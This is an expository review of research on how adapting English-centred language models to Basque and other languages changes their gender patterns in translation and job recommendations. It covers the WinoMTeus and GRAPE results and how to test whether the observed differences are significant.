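# Language adaptation of large language models and their sensitivity to gender patterns

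## What language adaptation is and how gender shows in language

Language adaptation is the further training of a large language model on text or instructions in one language, to make the model better in that language. A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Most of the strong models that anyone can download were trained mainly on English, and universities, companies and governments have since adapted them to Basque, Italian, Swahili, German and other languages. The added text contains examples of grammar and vocabulary, but also information about a society, including which jobs its writers associate with women and which with men. Adaptation may therefore change how a model reproduces social gender patterns.

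The Basque sentence *Erizaina berandu iritsi da* means "The nurse arrived late" and does not show whether the nurse is a man or a woman. A translator into Spanish usually has to choose between *el enfermero* for a man and *la enfermera* for a woman. Likewise, *ingeniaria* ("the engineer") becomes *el ingeniero* or *la ingeniera*. If a model makes the nurse a woman and the engineer a man, those genders cannot come from the source sentence. The preference may come from the model's initial, mostly English training, from the Basque text that developers added later, or from the Spanish convention of using the masculine when gender is unknown.

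### How developers adapt a model

The first stage in building any such model is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in the text the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then looks at the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token would have received a little more probability. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and parameters $\theta$, training lowers the average error

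$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A model learns social patterns from the statistics of text, even though gender appears nowhere in the formula. For example, if Spanish newspapers use *la enfermera* far more often than *el enfermero*, the model lowers its error by giving the feminine form more probability in similar sentences.

Continued pretraining uses the same formula, but the text is now mostly in the target language, and $\theta$ starts from the existing model's values instead of the random ones used when pretraining from scratch. In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good answers, usually counting only its errors on the answers, until it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text. Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs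 in Low-Resource Languages*, add a third stage, preference alignment, which trains the model to give the kinds of answers users prefer.

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard order for a small language as continued pretraining followed by instruction tuning, although the paper's Basque model, Latxa 3.1, starts from a model that already followed instructions in English. Not every project uses both stages. All of these routes count as language adaptation, so two "adapted" models may have been trained quite differently.

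The first Latxa models are a simple example of continued pretraining. In *Latxa*, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (2024) started with Meta's open Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They collected 4.3 million Basque documents, mostly news, encyclopedia articles and web pages, totaling 1.22 billion words or about 4.2 billion tokens. They added 500,000 English documents, another 0.9 billion tokens. Training ran for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each, or roughly two passes over the mixture.

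The English documents were included to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. An early 7B version trained without them scored 23.67% on a four-choice reading test in Basque, slightly worse than guessing and 13 points below the version with English. Other developers also include English. Corral and colleagues used 80% Basque and 20% English for Llama-eus-8B, and Moroni, Puccetti and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LLMs for Italian*, used 75% Italian and 25% English. Adapted models therefore rarely train on the new language alone. The English text, about a fifth of the additional training data, may reinforce associations the model first learned from English, including those about gender.

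Adaptation greatly improved Latxa's Basque. Llama 2 70B averaged 35.9% across seven Basque tests and Latxa 70B averaged 61.1%, compared with 30.7% for guessing. The smallest model improved less, from 32.1% to 40.9%. Llama 2 had barely any usable Basque before adaptation, which will matter when interpreting its answers to Basque questions about gender.

The main reason not to train a Basque model from scratch is that there is too little Basque text. Etxaniz and colleagues report that Basque makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, compared with 46% for English. Sainz and colleagues report that attempts to build models from scratch for small languages have struggled because of the lack of text, and that continuing to train an existing multilingual model has worked best so far. Continued training also takes little compute. Latxa 7B took about 950 GPU hours, or just over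 a day on 32 GPUs, and the 70B model took about five days on 256.

Moroni and colleagues grant that a model designed for Italian from the start would have one advantage, a vocabulary that fits the language. The tokenizer of Mistral 7B, an English-centred model, splits Italian web text into an average of 1.88 tokens per word, compared with 1.32 for English. They therefore replaced the vocabulary before continuing training. Most developers skip this step and accept the longer sequences.

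The deeper reason to adapt an existing model is to transfer what it learned in one language to another. Corral and colleagues distinguish formal competence in a language, meaning its grammar and vocabulary, from functional skills such as reasoning and knowledge of the world. They wanted Llama-eus-8B to learn formal competence from Basque text while keeping the functional skills it had learned from English. They largely succeeded, as the model's average on Basque tests rose from 48.75 to 61.22 and its English average fell by only about two points. An association between nursing and women belongs with knowledge of the world rather than grammar, so it is part of what developers are trying to preserve. Some English-language gender patterns are therefore likely to survive adaptation, but it is unclear how much a few billion tokens of new text can alter them.

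### Grammatical gender and social gender patterns

Grammatical gender is a language's system of marking nouns, articles or adjectives as masculine or feminine. A social gender pattern is a regularity in who does something or who people associate with it, such as the share of women among nurses. The two are easy to confuse because social patterns often show in grammar.

Spanish marks gender heavily, English lightly and Basque not at all. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) reports gendered references to people in 363 of 1,012 Spanish sentences and in 155 of the same sentences in English. English shows gender mostly in pronouns, possessives and a few nouns such as "waitress". In Spanish, the article, noun and adjective can all show it. The Spanish masculine also serves for mixed or unspecified groups, so *los investigadores* can mean male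 researchers or simply researchers. About 60% of the gendered Spanish sentences contained this generic masculine.

Basque has no grammatical gender, and even its personal pronouns are neutral. Swahili and Yoruba, to which developers have also adapted models, likewise lack masculine and feminine genders, whereas Hausa has both.

Basque text still conveys gender. Murillo and colleagues point out that some Basque words specify it. *Mutil* means boy and *emakume* means woman; *izeba* means aunt and *aitona* means grandfather. A few occupations have paired words, such as *andereño* for a female schoolteacher and *maisu* for a male one. Readers will also take Aitor, Lander and Asier for men, and Ane, Lide and Nahia for women. Gender patterns can also come from what people choose to write about. Suppose Basque newspapers quote many nurses with names like Ane and many engineers with names like Aitor.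 The words for nurse and engineer remain neutral, but a model that learns to predict such articles learns which names go with which jobs, and it can apply that association when a Spanish translation requires a grammatical gender. A model trained on a language without grammatical gender can therefore still learn gender patterns from the text.

Gender patterns differ from place to place, and grammar does not explain the differences. In the Basque employment figures that Murillo and colleagues collected, women make up 96.5% of housekeepers and 89.3% of receptionists. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who most often does various kinds of work. Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indian respondents leaned towards men. Americans also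 associated hairdressing with women, but Indians saw it as close to neutral. A model that applied American associations in Hindi would be wrong about India, and learning Hindi grammar would not correct the error.

Researchers look for three things when they compare a model's gender choices with a reference, such as labour statistics, survey answers or an equal split. Tracking is how closely the model's choices correlate with the reference across occupations. The masculine default is the tendency to use masculine forms when a person's gender is not given. Stereotype amplification means that gender differences are larger in the model's output than in the reference.

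A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Take three invented occupations in which women hold 10%, 50% and 90% of the jobs. If a model writes feminine forms 2%, 10% and 18% of the time, it tracks the reference perfectly, since its choices rise in exact proportion, but it still makes most of the workers in the third occupation men. A model that gives 0%, 50% and 100% has no masculine default overall but amplifies the stereotype at both ends. In their Basque translation test, Murillo and colleagues found moderate tracking in several systems, but all of them favoured masculine forms and rendered even housekeepers as men far too often.

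### Why the comparison needs a matched pair

To find out what adaptation does, researchers must compare an adapted model with the exact model it came from, on the same test in the same language. The two models form a matched pair, and the original is the base model. In many papers, "base" refers only to a model without instruction tuning, but the base model of a matched pair may well follow instructions already.

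Other comparisons mix the effect of adaptation with other differences between models. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked five models to recommend jobs for a friend. They illustrate the gender skew of Latxa 7B by comparing it with Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose recommendations were much more even. But the two models differ in Llama generation and instruction tuning as well as in Basque training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the Basque training. The right comparison for Latxa 7B is Llama 2 7B, which was also among the five. Similarly, Latxa 3.1 should be compared with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, and Llama-eus-8B with the base Llama 3.1. In each case, both models need to be tested in the same language.

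The origins of the models that recur in this literature are as follows.

| Model | Target language | Starting model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latxa 7B and 70B | Basque | Llama 2 7B and 70B | Continued pretraining |
| Latxa 3.1 8B and 70B | Basque | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B and 70B | Basque text together with English instructions |
| Llama-eus-8B | Basque | Llama 3.1 8B | Continued pretraining |
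| UlizaLlama3 | Swahili | Llama 3 8B | Continued pretraining, then instruction tuning |
| N-ATLaS | Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba | Llama 3 8B | Instruction tuning only |
| Sauerkraut | German | Differs by release | Differs by release |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM* was instruction-tuned on about 392 million tokens, much of it translated text, with roughly a third of the examples in English. The company gives the starting model only as "Llama-3 8B", which could mean either the plain or the instruction-tuned release, so it is unclear which of the two *N-ATLaS-LLM* should be compared with. Sauerkraut is a family of German models that VAGO Solutions has built on several different open models, so a result for "Sauerkraut" is hard to interpret without knowing the specific release.

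Adaptation gives the model new Basque text, renewed exposure to English, more training overall and a much better command of Basque. Even a perfectly matched pair of models shows only the combined effect of these changes. Attributing that effect to gender patterns in the Basque text would require a further control, such as the same base model given an equal amount of training on Basque text with different gender content.

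### Four positions

Results so far point to four possible effects of language adaptation. Adapted models may follow local gender patterns more closely, as Murillo and colleagues found when Latxa 3.1 tracked Basque employment figures better than Llama 3.1 did. Adaptation may strengthen stereotypes, as suggested by the skewed job recommendations that Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues obtained from Latxa 7B. Adapted models may mostly keep what they inherited from the original model, which fits the minimal differences that Sainz and colleagues measured between Llama 3.1 Instruct and its Basque version on a question-answering test of bias. Finally, a model may take on whatever the new data happen to contain. The main evidence for this comes from Kazemi and colleagues, who found that UlizaLlama3, tuned on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers, was the only one of eight models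 to shift towards women when the task changed from answering questions to writing scripts.

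## The case that adapted models follow local gender patterns more closely

The best evidence that adaptation brings a model closer to local gender patterns is the Basque translation test by Murillo and colleagues. When choosing between masculine and feminine forms, Latxa 3.1 followed Basque employment figures more closely than Llama 3.1 did. This held for the 8B and 70B versions, and for translation into Spanish and French. The researchers infer that "targeted language adaptation can enhance a model's sensitivity to gender patterns".

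A model trained mostly on English has little training data about working life in the Basque Country, so it relies on patterns learned from text about other places. Further training on Basque text can supply some of the missing information.

### How the test measures gender choices

The WinoMTeus test adapts WinoMT, a collection of English sentences. Each WinoMT sentence mentions two people by their occupations or roles and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them, and the task is to identify which. That task makes no sense in Basque, because Basque pronouns carry no gender. Murillo and colleagues therefore test which gender a system gives each occupation when it translates the sentence into Spanish or French.

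The researchers began with a glossary of 78 occupations, looking for Basque terms that fit both the English word and the culture. GPT-4o then translated the sentences, and the researchers corrected grammar, logic and unnatural phrasing by hand. They also changed emergency numbers, currencies and units of measurement to suit the Basque Country. Many English sentences differed only in the pronoun and became identical in Basque, so the researchers removed the duplicates. This left 1,827 sentences, or an average of 23 to 47 mentions of each occupation, depending on how many sentences name two occupations.

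Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assumed Identities* why gender bias can't be scored by comparing each sentence with a single correct translation. If the text gives no clue to a doctor's gender, translating "the doctor" with a masculine form is no more biased than using a feminine one. Bias appears only over many sentences, when a system keeps translating doctors as men and nurses as women. The score should therefore measure the share of feminine forms that a system produces for each occupation.

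To obtain these shares, Murillo and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to extract every occupation and its article from the translations. They took the gender from the article, or from the word's ending when the article was ambiguous, as in the French *l'infirmier* and *l'infirmière*. They checked 100 random sentences by hand and found the extraction 95.5% accurate. Random errors at this rate would slightly lower every system's correlation, but they would distort the comparison between Llama and Latxa only if they were more common in one model's translations.

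The reference distribution came from Lanbide, the Basque public employment service, as of July 2025. The researchers matched Lanbide's job categories by hand to the closest occupation in the glossary. They then calculated a Pearson correlation for each system. If $f_i$ is the percentage of feminine translations for occupation $i$ and $w_i$ is the percentage of women in that occupation, the correlation is

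$$r=\frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(w_i-\bar w)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i-\bar w)^2}},$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar w$ are averages over all occupations. A value of 1 means that feminine forms rise in exact step with women's share of the jobs, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

### What changed between Llama 3.1 and Latxa 3.1

The two models form a matched pair at each size. Murillo and colleagues gave both the same instructions and sentences, and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 so that others could reproduce the results. The correlations with the Lanbide figures were as follows.

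| Translation from Basque into | Size | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Latxa 3.1 Instruct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8B | 0.066 | 0.270 | 0.204 |
| Spanish | 70B | 0.215 | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| French | 8B | 0.158 | 0.311 | 0.153 |
| French | 70B | 0.254 | 0.352 | 0.098 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that can be explained by a straight-line relationship with the other. For the 8B models translating into Spanish, this share rose from 0.4% with Llama to about 7% with Latxa. For the 70B models, it rose from about 5% to 17%. Latxa's gender choices therefore still depended mostly on other things, but they were much more closely related to Basque employment than Llama's were.

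Adapting a model also raised the correlation more than using a larger one did. The small Latxa model had a correlation of 0.270 in Spanish and 0.311 in French, compared with 0.215 and 0.254 for the large Llama model, which has almost nine times as many parameters. Llama 70B ranked thirteenth of the 15 systems that translated into Spanish. Latxa 70B ranked third, ahead of Google Translate (0.390) and two translation services built for Basque, Batua (0.320) and Itzuli (0.284).

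Independent evidence suggests that this adaptation taught the model about Basque life. Sainz and colleagues tested the same pairs on BertaQA, a multiple-choice test with separate sets of questions about Basque culture and the wider world. On the local questions, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 65.2% at 8B and from 53.5% to 77.7% at 70B, which put the 70B Latxa model ahead of GPT-4o (74.8%). On the global questions, it rose by only about 8 and 4 points. Training text with enough local detail to raise accuracy on Basque culture by 20 points or more may well also have enough to change the model's expectations about Basque nurses and engineers. This link is a conjecture, however, because BertaQA has no questions about the gender of workers.

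Research on Norwegian points in the same direction. *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2022) compared four Norwegian models with two multilingual ones, using gendered pronouns, first names and occupations from Norway's statistics bureau. The Norwegian models were much closer to the real distribution for occupations that clearly lean towards one gender, but no model correctly represented the occupations that men and women share about equally. These results are weaker evidence about adaptation than the Basque ones, because the Norwegian and multilingual models were not matched pairs.

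Other systems reached higher correlations than Latxa without being adapted specifically to Basque. GPT-5 scored 0.487 in Spanish and 0.424 in French. NLLB-200, Meta's 3.3-billion-parameter translation model for 200 languages, scored 0.440 in Spanish and 0.430 in French. Adaptation is therefore at most one way to make a model track Basque employment. Murillo and colleagues suggest that training for translation also helps. To support this, they list GPT-5 with the translation models, although elsewhere they class it as a general-purpose model.

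Latxa's gain may also come from a better command of Basque, which would lead it to misidentify fewer occupations. The results of GPT-5 and NLLB-200 are consistent with this explanation. A correlation with Basque figures also does not show that the pattern is specifically Basque, since women make up most nurses in many countries.

### The masculine default survives adaptation

To measure the masculine default, Murillo and colleagues use GRAPE, short for Gender Ratio Probabilities, a score that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues introduced. It is the model's share of a gender divided by the reference share, minus 1:

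$$\text{GRAPE}_g=\frac{p_g-p_g^{\text{ref}}}{p_g^{\text{ref}}}=\frac{p_g}{p_g^{\text{ref}}}-1.$$

GRAPE-M applies the formula to masculine forms and GRAPE-F to feminine forms. A GRAPE-M of 0 means masculine forms are as common as in the reference, and 1 means they are twice as common. The lowest score is −1, for a model that never uses masculine forms.

Housekeepers had the highest GRAPE-M of any occupation in WinoMTeus, at 23.4 for Spanish. In the Lanbide figures 96.5% of housekeepers are women, so the reference share for men is 3.5%. If 23.4 is the average over all systems, the average masculine share was

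$$(23.4+1)\times 3.5\% \approx 85\%.$$

The systems treated housekeepers as men about 85% of the time, though roughly one housekeeper in 29 is a man. The same calculation is possible for the other four occupations the researchers list.

| Occupation | Women in the Lanbide figures | GRAPE-M, Spanish | Highest possible GRAPE-M | Implied masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 27.6 | 85% |
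| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 12.7 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 8.3 | 93% |
| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 6.6 | over 100% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 6.2 | 95% |

The cashier score must contain a small error, because a system that made every cashier a man would score only 6.6. The table also shows that GRAPE is a poor guide to which occupation a system treats worst. Housekeepers have by far the highest score but the lowest masculine share of the five. Their score is high because the formula divides by 3.5% for housekeepers, compared with 13.8% for hairdressers.

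For the same reason, GRAPE-M and GRAPE-F are hard to compare. If women hold 90% of the jobs in an occupation, GRAPE-M can reach 9 but GRAPE-F cannot exceed 0.11. Murillo and colleagues describe the feminine bias for nurses as very weak because GRAPE-F was only 0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French. But a score of 0.18 requires that women make up at most about 85% of the nurses in the reference, and at that limit it means that every nurse in the translations was a woman.

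GRAPE scores also depend on the reference. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues calculate GRAPE against both labour statistics and an equal split, because they regard realism and equality as separate standards that can conflict. Against an equal split, the 85% masculine share for housekeepers gives a GRAPE-M of only 0.7. A system that made half of all housekeepers men would score a perfect 0 against an equal split but 13.3 against the Basque statistics.

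Every system that Murillo and colleagues tested favoured masculine forms, including both Latxa models. Latxa 70B was among the three most accurate on housekeepers in Spanish, with GPT-5 and NLLB-200, which suggests that its higher correlation came with a somewhat weaker masculine default for at least this occupation. The researchers do not give Llama 70B's score for housekeepers, so it is unclear how much adaptation contributed.

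WinoMTeus consists of sentences built from templates, but the same default appears in translations of ordinary Basque writing. In *Gender bias in MT from Basque into Spanish*, Ceberio, Elejalde and colleagues (2026) used Elia, another service in the WinoMTeus comparison, to translate passages from literature, news and science. They chose 51 occupations that are common among either men or women in Spain. Where the Basque did not specify gender, Elia used the masculine for 94% of mentions of the typically male occupations and the feminine for 1%. For the typically female occupations, it used the masculine for 76% and the feminine for 17%.

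Elia's translations therefore varied with who usually does a job, but they were unlikely to make the worker a woman even in the jobs where women are most common. When they did use feminine forms, the choice could be stereotyped. Ceberio and colleagues found several sentences in which the neutral Basque phrase for "doctors and nurses" became *médicos y enfermeras*, with male doctors and female nurses.

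Murillo and colleagues attribute the masculine default to the generic masculine of Spanish and French and to the frequency of masculine forms in the training data. This would explain why training on Basque text does not remove it. A model can learn from a few billion tokens of Basque that most housekeepers are women, but that text contains almost no examples of how Spanish writers refer to a housekeeper whose gender they do not know.

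The default also affects how to read the correlations, because if a model uses the masculine for nearly everyone, its correlation depends on the few occupations it puts in the feminine. Suppose that women's share of jobs averages 40% across 78 occupations, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and that four of the occupations are 90% female. A model that uses the feminine for one of those four and the masculine for every other occupation has a correlation of 0.19. If it uses the feminine for all four and the masculine for the rest, the correlation is 0.39.

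This hypothetical gain is about as large as the actual gain between Llama 70B and Latxa 70B, yet it comes from three of the 78 occupations. Latxa's gain may come from many more. Checking would require each model's feminine share for each occupation, but most of the scores that Murillo and colleagues report for individual occupations combine all the systems.

### Whether the gains could be due to chance

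Murillo and colleagues tested whether each correlation differs from zero. In Spanish, the correlation is not significant for Llama 8B but is significant at the 5% level for Latxa 8B. It is significant only at the 10% level for Llama 70B and at the 1% level for Latxa 70B. These tests do not compare the models with each other, so they do not show that either Latxa model tracks employment significantly better than its Llama counterpart.

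Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, describe it as a common fallacy to conclude that two correlations differ because one is significant and the other is not. Two correlations that hardly differ can fall on either side of the significance threshold. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives an example with nearly as many observations as WinoMTeus has occupations. In a class of 73 programming students, grades correlated significantly with a measurement of the right hand (−0.22) but not with the same measurement of the left (−0.13). A direct test of the difference had a p-value of 0.46, so the data gave no reason to think that the two correlations differed.

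Murillo and colleagues do not directly test the difference between Llama and Latxa. The calculation below uses their correlations but is not from their paper. It assumes that each correlation includes all 78 occupations in the glossary. Their significance levels for Spanish support this assumption, because those levels are consistent only with about 75 to 81 occupations.

The first step is to convert each correlation with Fisher's transformation,

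$$Z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which makes the size of the random error nearly the same for every value of $r$. For the 8B models in Spanish, Llama's 0.066 becomes 0.066 and Latxa's 0.270 becomes 0.277, a difference of 0.211. If the two correlations came from separate sets of occupations, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2/(78-3)}=0.163$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$z=\frac{0.211}{0.163}\approx 1.3.$$

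A value this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in five if the models tracked employment equally well. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96, and Latxa 8B would have needed a correlation of about 0.37 to reach it.

However, the two correlations do not come from separate sets of occupations. Both models translated the same sentences, and the researchers compared both with the same employment figures. If the models also tend to put the same occupations in the feminine, much of the random error is common to both and cancels out when one correlation is subtracted from the other. The test should then use a smaller standard error. One method that García-Pérez found reliable for normally distributed data, by the statisticians Dunn and Clark, uses

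$$z=\frac{(Z_2-Z_1)\sqrt{n-3}}{\sqrt{2-2c}},\qquad c=\frac{r_{12}(1-r_1^2-r_2^2)-\tfrac12 r_1r_2(1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2)}{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}.$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are Llama's and Latxa's correlations with the employment figures, and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two models' feminine shares across occupations. The result depends heavily on $r_{12}$, which Murillo and colleagues do not report.

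| Pair | z if treated as independent | z if $r_{12}=0.5$ | z if $r_{12}=0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 8B | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Spanish, 70B | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| French, 8B | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| French, 70B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

For the 8B models in Spanish, the gain becomes significant once $r_{12}$ exceeds about 0.57. A correlation that high is plausible, because Latxa began as a copy of Llama and both models processed the same sentences. But Llama 8B handles Basque poorly and may have assigned many genders almost at random, which would make $r_{12}$ low. In French, neither gain would be significant even if $r_{12}$ were 0.7.

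These z values are also approximate. The formula assumes normally distributed data, whereas the feminine shares probably cluster near zero with a few high values. In simulations, García-Pérez found that such tests can give far too many false positives when the data are strongly skewed. The calculation also accounts only for chance variation in which occupations the test includes. Murillo and colleagues used one prompt, and they warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can noticeably change the translations.

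All four gains are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation than it would be for any one of them alone. If the four were independent, combining the z values in the first column would give 2.1, just above the threshold. But all four use the same Basque sentences and employment figures, and each model appears in both the Spanish and the French results. The two Latxa models also trained on the same Basque text. An unusual feature of the sentences or of the Lanbide categories could therefore produce all four gains. Accounting for the similarity between Llama's and Latxa's choices, however, would raise the 2.1 if that similarity is substantial.

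Adding occupations would reduce this uncertainty, but translating more sentences about the same 78 would do little. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues built an English test set that covers all 436 groups at the most detailed level of the international classification of occupations. If a Basque test covered as many groups and the 8B models' correlations in Spanish were again 0.066 and 0.270, z would be 3.1 even with the two correlations treated as independent.

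## The case that adaptation strengthens gender stereotypes

Latxa 7B gave more gender-skewed job suggestions than Llama 2 7B, the model it was adapted from, although the later Latxa 3.1 tracked Basque employment better than its own base model. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues asked Latxa 7B and Llama 2 7B to suggest jobs for a friend, and varied the friend's pronoun. When the friend lived in the United States, Latxa's gender-skew scores were up to four times as high as Llama 2's.

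Latxa frequently suggested work as a waitress or cleaner when the friend was "she", and as a manager or engineer when the friend was "he". The researchers had expected further training on Basque to weaken a model's gendered associations, not strengthen them, because they reasoned that Basque relies less on information about gender than English does.

### How the job test works

In each prompt, a user explains that a friend has lost a job and may have to return to another country, and asks which jobs the friend should consider before then. The friend comes from one of 25 countries. The English pronoun is *he*, *she*, singular *they* or *xe*, a newer pronoun that some non-binary people use. The researchers wrote the request in three ways and ran each version 50 times, which makes

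$$25 \times 4 \times 3 \times 50 = 15{,}000$$

prompts for each country where the friend might be living. Llama 2 and Latxa received only English prompts, with the United States and the United Kingdom as host countries. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version also received prompts in Spanish and German. A fifth model, Alpaca, is an instruction-tuned model that the researchers included to study the effect of such tuning. In total they ran 300,000 prompts.

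The models answered in free text, so another language model, Cohere's Command R+, extracted the job titles and sorted them into 22 categories from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. People who sorted a random sample of 250 titles chose the same category as Command R+ 87.6% of the time. If the errors are random, they mix the categories together and make every model look somewhat more even than it is.

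Unlike in the Basque translation test, the prompt gives the gender and the model chooses the occupation, so a masculine default cannot explain the skew.

### How the measures work

Both measures compare the observed shares with an equal split. Take all the suggestions in one category, such as cleaning, and let $p_g$ be the share that came from prompts with pronoun $g$. With four pronouns, an equal split gives each a share of $u_g = 1/4$. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of shares:

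$$\lVert p-u\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_g (p_g-u_g)^2}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of shares with the average of the two, $m_g = (p_g+u_g)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,u)=\tfrac12\sum_g p_g\log_2\frac{p_g}{m_g}+\tfrac12\sum_g u_g\log_2\frac{u_g}{m_g}.$$

Both are 0 when the shares are equal and grow as they move apart. The following invented categories have 100 suggestions each.

| Category | he | she | they | xe | L2 norm | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
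|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Cleaning | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Engineering | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Neither measure depends on which pronoun has the largest share. If the 70 engineering suggestions had been for women, the scores would be the same, so a high score alone is not evidence of a stereotype. In the sales category, men and women receive equal numbers of suggestions, but the scores are well above 0 because few of the suggestions are for *they* or *xe*. A model that often fails to answer questions containing *xe* would therefore appear gender-biased even if it treated men and women identically.

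Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found that the two measures ranked their results almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.99, and took this as confirmation that the results are reliable. But both measures use the same shares, so any error in the shares would affect both, and in practice they amount to one piece of evidence.

### How large the difference is

The fourfold difference is a maximum, measured with the United States as the host country. The researchers also report that Latxa was less stable with that host country, which it associated more strongly with prestigious, masculine-coded jobs. The gap between Latxa and Llama 2 may therefore be smaller for the United Kingdom. The researchers report that Latxa's gender skew was significantly higher than that of Llama 3 8B Instruct, but they report no significance test comparing Latxa with Llama 2.

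The examples show that at least some of Latxa's skew followed gender stereotypes. For a friend from Canada, it strongly associated *he* with prestigious work such as project management and computing, and *she* with caregiving and cleaning. It left out non-binary pronouns or put them in marginal categories. Both Latxa and Llama 3 often gave low-status, feminized jobs to women and non-binary people from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco, and reserved high-status jobs for Western men.

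Suggesting "waitress" to women does not by itself show a skew, because waiters and waitresses both belong to the food preparation and serving category, and a model could suggest "waiter" to men just as often. The categories in which Latxa made hardly any suggestions for *she* are stronger evidence, because difficulty with *xe* alone could not produce that pattern.

The result also depends on using an equal split as the reference. The researchers acknowledge that other references may also be suitable, and that the best response might be to ask about the friend's qualifications before suggesting anything. Still, an equal split is easier to defend for job advice than for a description of the workforce, because when two friends differ only in pronoun, there is no other basis for recommending different careers.

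Latxa's skew is also compatible with the Basque translation result. If adaptation strengthens a model's association between women and cleaning, the model's output moves further from an equal split but may correlate better with employment figures.

### Whether weaker English could produce the skew

Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues name two possible confounds, one of which is that Latxa comes from a model trained mainly on English. The English training could explain why Latxa has gendered associations at all, but not why they are stronger than those of Llama 2, which had the same English training.

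The other, more serious problem is that they prompted Latxa only in English, so the test shows how Basque adaptation changed the model's behaviour in English but not how Latxa would answer the Basque speakers it was built for. They conclude that models trained on gender-neutral languages may amplify gendered assumptions when working in grammatically gendered ones, but English has little grammatical gender, and they did not prompt Latxa in Spanish or German.

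Further training may have weakened Latxa's English. A model with weaker English could rely more on a prompt's simplest cues, such as *she*, and less on the rest of the friend's situation. It might also handle a rare pronoun like *xe* less well. Errors in the prompts may have made this worse. As printed, one English template produces "lost he's job", and two produce errors such as "if they does not find work". Unless the researchers' code corrected these, the prompts with *they* contained more mistakes than those with *he* or *she*.

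A severe loss of English ability is unlikely, however, because Latxa's additional training text included English to prevent it, and Llama-eus-8B, a similar Basque model, lost little of its ability in English. The English text may have contributed to the skew.

The researchers suggest repeating the test in a language without grammatical gender, such as Basque. The prompts would have to indicate gender with names or nouns instead of pronouns. But Llama 2 barely understands Basque, so a difference between the two models could reflect Latxa's better command of the language. Scoring the existing English answers for *he* and *she* alone would be a more informative first step, because it would remove the effect of unfamiliar pronouns.

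### Whether the models answered often enough

Neither Llama 2 nor Latxa was instruction-tuned, so a request for job ideas could produce a list of jobs, further questions or an unrelated story. The researchers could count only the jobs that appeared. If adaptation changed how often the model answered each type of prompt, it could change the pronoun shares without changing which jobs the model associates with women.

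The number of jobs varied greatly between models. In English, Llama 3 produced 7,837 jobs, about 0.3 per prompt, and its instruction-tuned version produced 281,124, about 9 per prompt. The totals for Llama 2, Alpaca and Latxa ranged from 57,063 to 197,764, and the closest two differed by a third.

Small samples rarely split evenly, so a model that produces fewer jobs will tend to have higher scores. If each of $n$ suggestions in a category is equally likely to come from any of the four pronouns, the L2 norm will typically be about

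$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{4n}}.$$

The typical score is 0.27 for 10 suggestions, 0.09 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. The totals for Llama 2 and Latxa differ by at most a factor of 3.5, which would change the typical score by at most a factor of 1.9. Sample size alone is therefore unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, although it could matter in rare categories. The formula also assumes the suggestions are independent, but a single answer may list several similar jobs.

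### Instruction tuning and the language of the prompt

Llama 3 8B Instruct was the most even model, with the lowest scores on both measures in every condition. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models consistently had the least gender and country bias, improving on models without such tuning by what they describe as a wide margin.

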